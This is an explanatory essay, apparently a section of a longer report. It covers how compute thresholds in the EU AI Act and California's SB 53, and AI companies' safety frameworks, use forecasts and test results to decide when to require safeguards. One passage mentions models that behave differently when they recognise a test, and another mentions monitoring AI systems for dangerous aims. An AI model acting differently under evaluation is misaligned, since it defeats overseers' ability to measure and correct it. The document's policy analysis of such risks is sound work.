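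Good short-term forecasters don't seem to share a view of the long term. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with the probabilities they gave to various catastrophes by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as those who expected it later.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts did, while the public's estimates hardly changed. Superforecasters now expect AI to reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success in 2028, while experts expect it in 2030. An assessor who adjusts superforecasters' estimates upwards because of the 2022 results would be correcting for caution that superforecasters have already partly given up.

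## How laws and company safety rules use the two kinds of evidence

Forecasts have usually underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve, and tests often can't show the limits of the best models' abilities. Lawmakers and companies still have to decide when a developer must do more to prevent harm. Most of their rules start with a trajectory signal, usually compute, and use test results later.

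### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. Developers can count operations more easily than they can measure capabilities, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP qualifies. The first section's example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, falls short at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP but would cross the threshold with 17 trillion tokens. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data as well as pretraining.

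A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will, so this duty can begin before training ends. Other evidence can change a model's classification in either direction. The developer can argue in the notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the extra duties apply if the Commission disagrees. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy and number of users.

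The duties include testing models, reducing the risks found and reporting serious incidents. They have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can also change the compute threshold without a new law.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, falls below the thresholds in both SB 53 and the AI Act. The Commission could still designate a model like R1 because of its test results, but SB 53 has no way to add a model that used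 less compute. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

### Arguments for and against using compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute is the best first filter. It correlates with capability, and a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Outsiders can check the figure from the number of chips and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second take 29 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The filter is also hard to get around, because a developer that cuts compute to stay below the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and they want it to trigger notification and testing. The test results would then determine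 which safeguards a model needs.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work. Small models often outperform older models many times their size. Better data, tools and extra compute when a model answers can add abilities with little extra training compute. Hooker recommends thresholds that are updated as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

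A filter can tolerate many false alarms, because the models it catches go on to proper tests. Hooker's criticism matters most for the models the filter misses, since the law then doesn't require anyone to test them. The weak correlation between compute and capability among leading models matters much less, because a first filter only has to separate leading developers from the thousands of others, and compute does that well.

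### What the thresholds catch and miss

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would instead cover about 15 new models a year. That keeps the workload steady, but older models escape scrutiny as the largest run grows, even if they are just as dangerous as before.

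Better methods cause the opposite problem by making training cheaper. The price of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test, for example, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of falling costs. Developers who spend the same amount get better models, and developers with less money can reach a level once open only to the richest. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and other developers reach them later.

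Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, well above both legal thresholds. If better methods cut the compute needed 3.5-fold a year, as in the regression on released models, a developer could reproduce the capability with less than 10²⁵ FLOP after 2.7 years. At Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, it would take 18 months. An unusually efficient developer could do it sooner. Governments would still have had a warning from the threshold, because the first model with the capability would have gone through testing. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use this period to build defences or to slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

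Some narrow models use far less training compute than the thresholds. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon. A law meant to cover such tools would need a different filter, such as the type of training data.

Neither law counts the compute a model uses to answer. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, an attacker who pays for 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques also let a developer match an older model with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. A model just over the EU's threshold could therefore match an older one just over California's. Adding inference compute to the total would not solve the problem, because the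 amount depends on what each user spends after release. Regulators could instead require the developer to test the model with as much compute as a well-funded attacker could afford.

### How companies decide when to test again

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of the commitments are voluntary, but SB 53 can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, so the companies' chosen triggers now have some legal force.

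Early frameworks used effective compute to schedule tests. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's 2023 policy required them at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months, because better tools and fine-tuning can improve a model without a new training run. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force in May 2025, allowed up to six months' worth of such improvements between tests.

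A model can cross a threshold between two tests, so companies set a warning level below it. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the two levels, wider than the fourfold increase between tests. In the worst case, a model tests just below the warning level and is next tested at four times the effective compute, which leaves a factor of only 1.5 before the threshold. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year (fourfold from more training compute and 3.5-fold from better methods), the company then has less than two months before the model reaches the threshold.

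To guarantee enough time for safeguards, the margin has to be at least:

*margin = k × g*<sup>L</sup>

Here *k* is the growth in effective compute between tests, *g* is its growth per year, and *L* is the lead time in years. With *k* at 4, *g* at 14 and a lead time of eight months, the company needs a margin of about 23-fold. If the safeguards take two weeks, a 4.4-fold margin is enough. Evaluators also have to convert the margin into a test score. If a dangerous task had the same slope that Mertens and colleagues found for academic questions, and the threshold were a score of 50%, the alarm would be set at 35% for a sixfold margin and 25% for a 23-fold margin.

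Setting the alarm lower flags more models that turn out to be safe. It also requires tests that can measure abilities far below the threshold, which is difficult when abilities appear suddenly. Companies can also save time by writing the next set of tests and safeguards in advance. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to defining the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. A later version only outlined the most demanding weapons safeguards and left the details to a future update.

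Companies can also rewrite their triggers. Anthropic introduced a third version of its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July. The May revision changed one of its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Frequent revisions may make sense when the evidence changes quickly, but they make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is following its rules or adjusting them to suit its next model.

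### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, although it had not established that the model needed them. According to ETO AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, the policy required this level for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The safeguards protect against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces.

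Anthropic used a forecast first and test results later. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it said that, based on its weapons tests, there was a substantial probability that its next model would need the stronger safeguards, and that it was already preparing them. Three months later, in one small trial of Opus 4, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help and 25% with only the internet. Producing a working weapon takes much more than a good written plan, so the result did not show that the model had crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could not rule this out for Opus 4, although it had for earlier models. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, kept the standard protections.

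OpenAI took a similar approach with ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. In February 2025, the company said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In June, it said it expected future models to reach the "High" level of biological capability in its safety framework, and described the safeguards it was preparing. When it launched ChatGPT agent in July, it treated the agent as High and switched on those safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent met the framework's definition of High, which was being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

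Both companies prepared safeguards because of a trend and activated them because tests could not rule out danger. If they had waited for proof before starting work, they would have had to delay the models or release them without the safeguards. But filters that block dangerous biology questions can also block legitimate research, and running them on every conversation takes compute.

Activating a safeguard early also doesn't ensure that it works everywhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in Anthropic's filter coverage that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists on the company's report, notes that Anthropic didn't notice the gap earlier and, after finding it, revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk to be less favourable.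 Anthropic assessed capabilities cautiously throughout those 11 months, but part of the protection required by that assessment was missing.

### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold that a forecast alone can trigger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the baseline rate. In the second case, automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

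In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from automated research to be very low. Its models had saturated its tests of autonomous work, so the tests could contribute little and the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim. METR also criticised the company for overlooking acceleration that could come before full automation.

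Anthropic's next report, in August, covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup of more than two plausible.

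METR used figures from the private version to calculate that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. These views are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the risk becomes high. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

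The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. If the standard error were 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, which fits the researchers' leaning. But the evidence did not support the impression "less than two" gave the public, that the figure was safely below the threshold.

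By autumn the estimates had risen. METR put Anthropic's rate of progress in October at about twice the old one, and Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, wrote on 6 November that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the threshold met by its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second about where the company's research is heading.

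Most of the forecast behind the decision is secret. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it. Outsiders can see that the company applied its rule, but they can't judge whether it should have done so in July or was right to do so in November.

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to watch for threats from staff and from AI systems, and systematically check whether its models have dangerous aims. The policy also lists more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to alone.

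### Should duties wait for proof?

One side of the policy debate wants duties to depend on demonstrated ability. If a test shows a model breaking into a well-defended network, a court can examine the result and the developer can try to refute it. Forecasts are much easier to dispute. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up varied so much with the method that a regulator who tried to enforce a twofold threshold could expect a long argument. Good forecasters have also been surprised. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

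False alarms can also harm people outside the company. They can deprive doctors and researchers of a useful model, or impose expenses that only large developers can afford. Duties that depend on a company's own forecasts give it a reason to forecast slow progress, or to avoid writing forecasts down. And if regulators often restrict models that turn out to be harmless, developers and the public may stop taking their warnings seriously.

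The other side argues that waiting for proof uses up the time left to prepare. Anthropic says in its investor filing that much of the evidence on acceleration comes from "lagging indicators", and it admitted in a November amendment that it had not identified a past acceleration until afterwards. By the time a trend in scores is clear, the faster research has already happened. Tests may also never provide proof if they are saturated or if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. A developer also can't recall a model's weights once they are public.

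Under the cost-and-loss rule, a safeguard that costs 5% of the loss it would avert is worth building even if nearly 19 in 20 alarms are false. This is a strong argument for cheap safeguards that the developer can later remove, but a much weaker one for banning a model, which costs far more and may be hard to reverse.

The two sides are often arguing about different decisions. Someone who wants proof before a government blocks a release could still accept a forecast as a reason to start building safeguards. They disagree more sharply about what to do when a developer cannot show whether a model is dangerous. In that case, a rule that requires proof of danger favours release, while one that requires evidence of safety favours waiting. This case becomes more common as tests saturate, so who has to provide the evidence matters more than the exact threshold.

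### Which evidence suits which decision

The evidence a decision needs depends mainly on how costly a mistake would be and how much time is left to correct it.

| Decision | Suitable evidence | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which developers must report | Training compute, with benchmark scores for efficient models below the threshold | Paperwork and some testing | Nobody has a duty to test the model |
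| Scheduling tests | Growth in effective compute, time since the last test, or a jump in cheap benchmark scores | An extra round of tests | A model crosses a threshold unnoticed |
| Preparing safeguards | A forecast of ability at the end of the lead time, including the early end of its range | Engineering work that nobody needed | Safeguards arrive after the danger |
| Restricting release | Thorough tests of the model itself, plus trends where the tests set no upper limit | Lost benefits and revenue | Severe harm, possibly irreversible |

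Compute is sufficient for the first decision because that decision only has to be roughly right. To schedule tests, companies should use several triggers and test as soon as any one applies, since each can miss a different kind of progress. Preparing safeguards requires a forecast with a range and a date. The current model's compute and latest score are only inputs to that forecast.

Restricting a release requires the most evidence about the particular model, but tests can fail to provide enough when the decision is hardest. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results were consistent with a model roughly on trend, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects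 lasting several weeks. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) ran only a few tests of its own, over ten business days. It relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview, along with background trends.

Developers who rely on trends can miss the kind of jump that would most justify holding a model back, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. They can reduce that risk by releasing a model in stages, first to selected organisations and then to everyone, as Anthropic did with its most capable hacking models. Each stage adds evidence about the actual model while a mistake is still fairly easy to reverse.

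A delay can also give safeguards time to catch up. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep pace with development. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that the company wanted to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking and could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. A six-week delay is useful if the safeguards are nearly finished, but it would be far too short for a company that had only just started on safeguards that take eight months.

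Delaying a release also does little about the risk behind the acceleration threshold, which comes from using models inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged this gap in its October roadmap and suggested that rules on releasing dangerous models might need to come with measures on the speed of research. A trend or forecast has to trigger such measures, because no test of a single model can measure the pace of research across a series of models.
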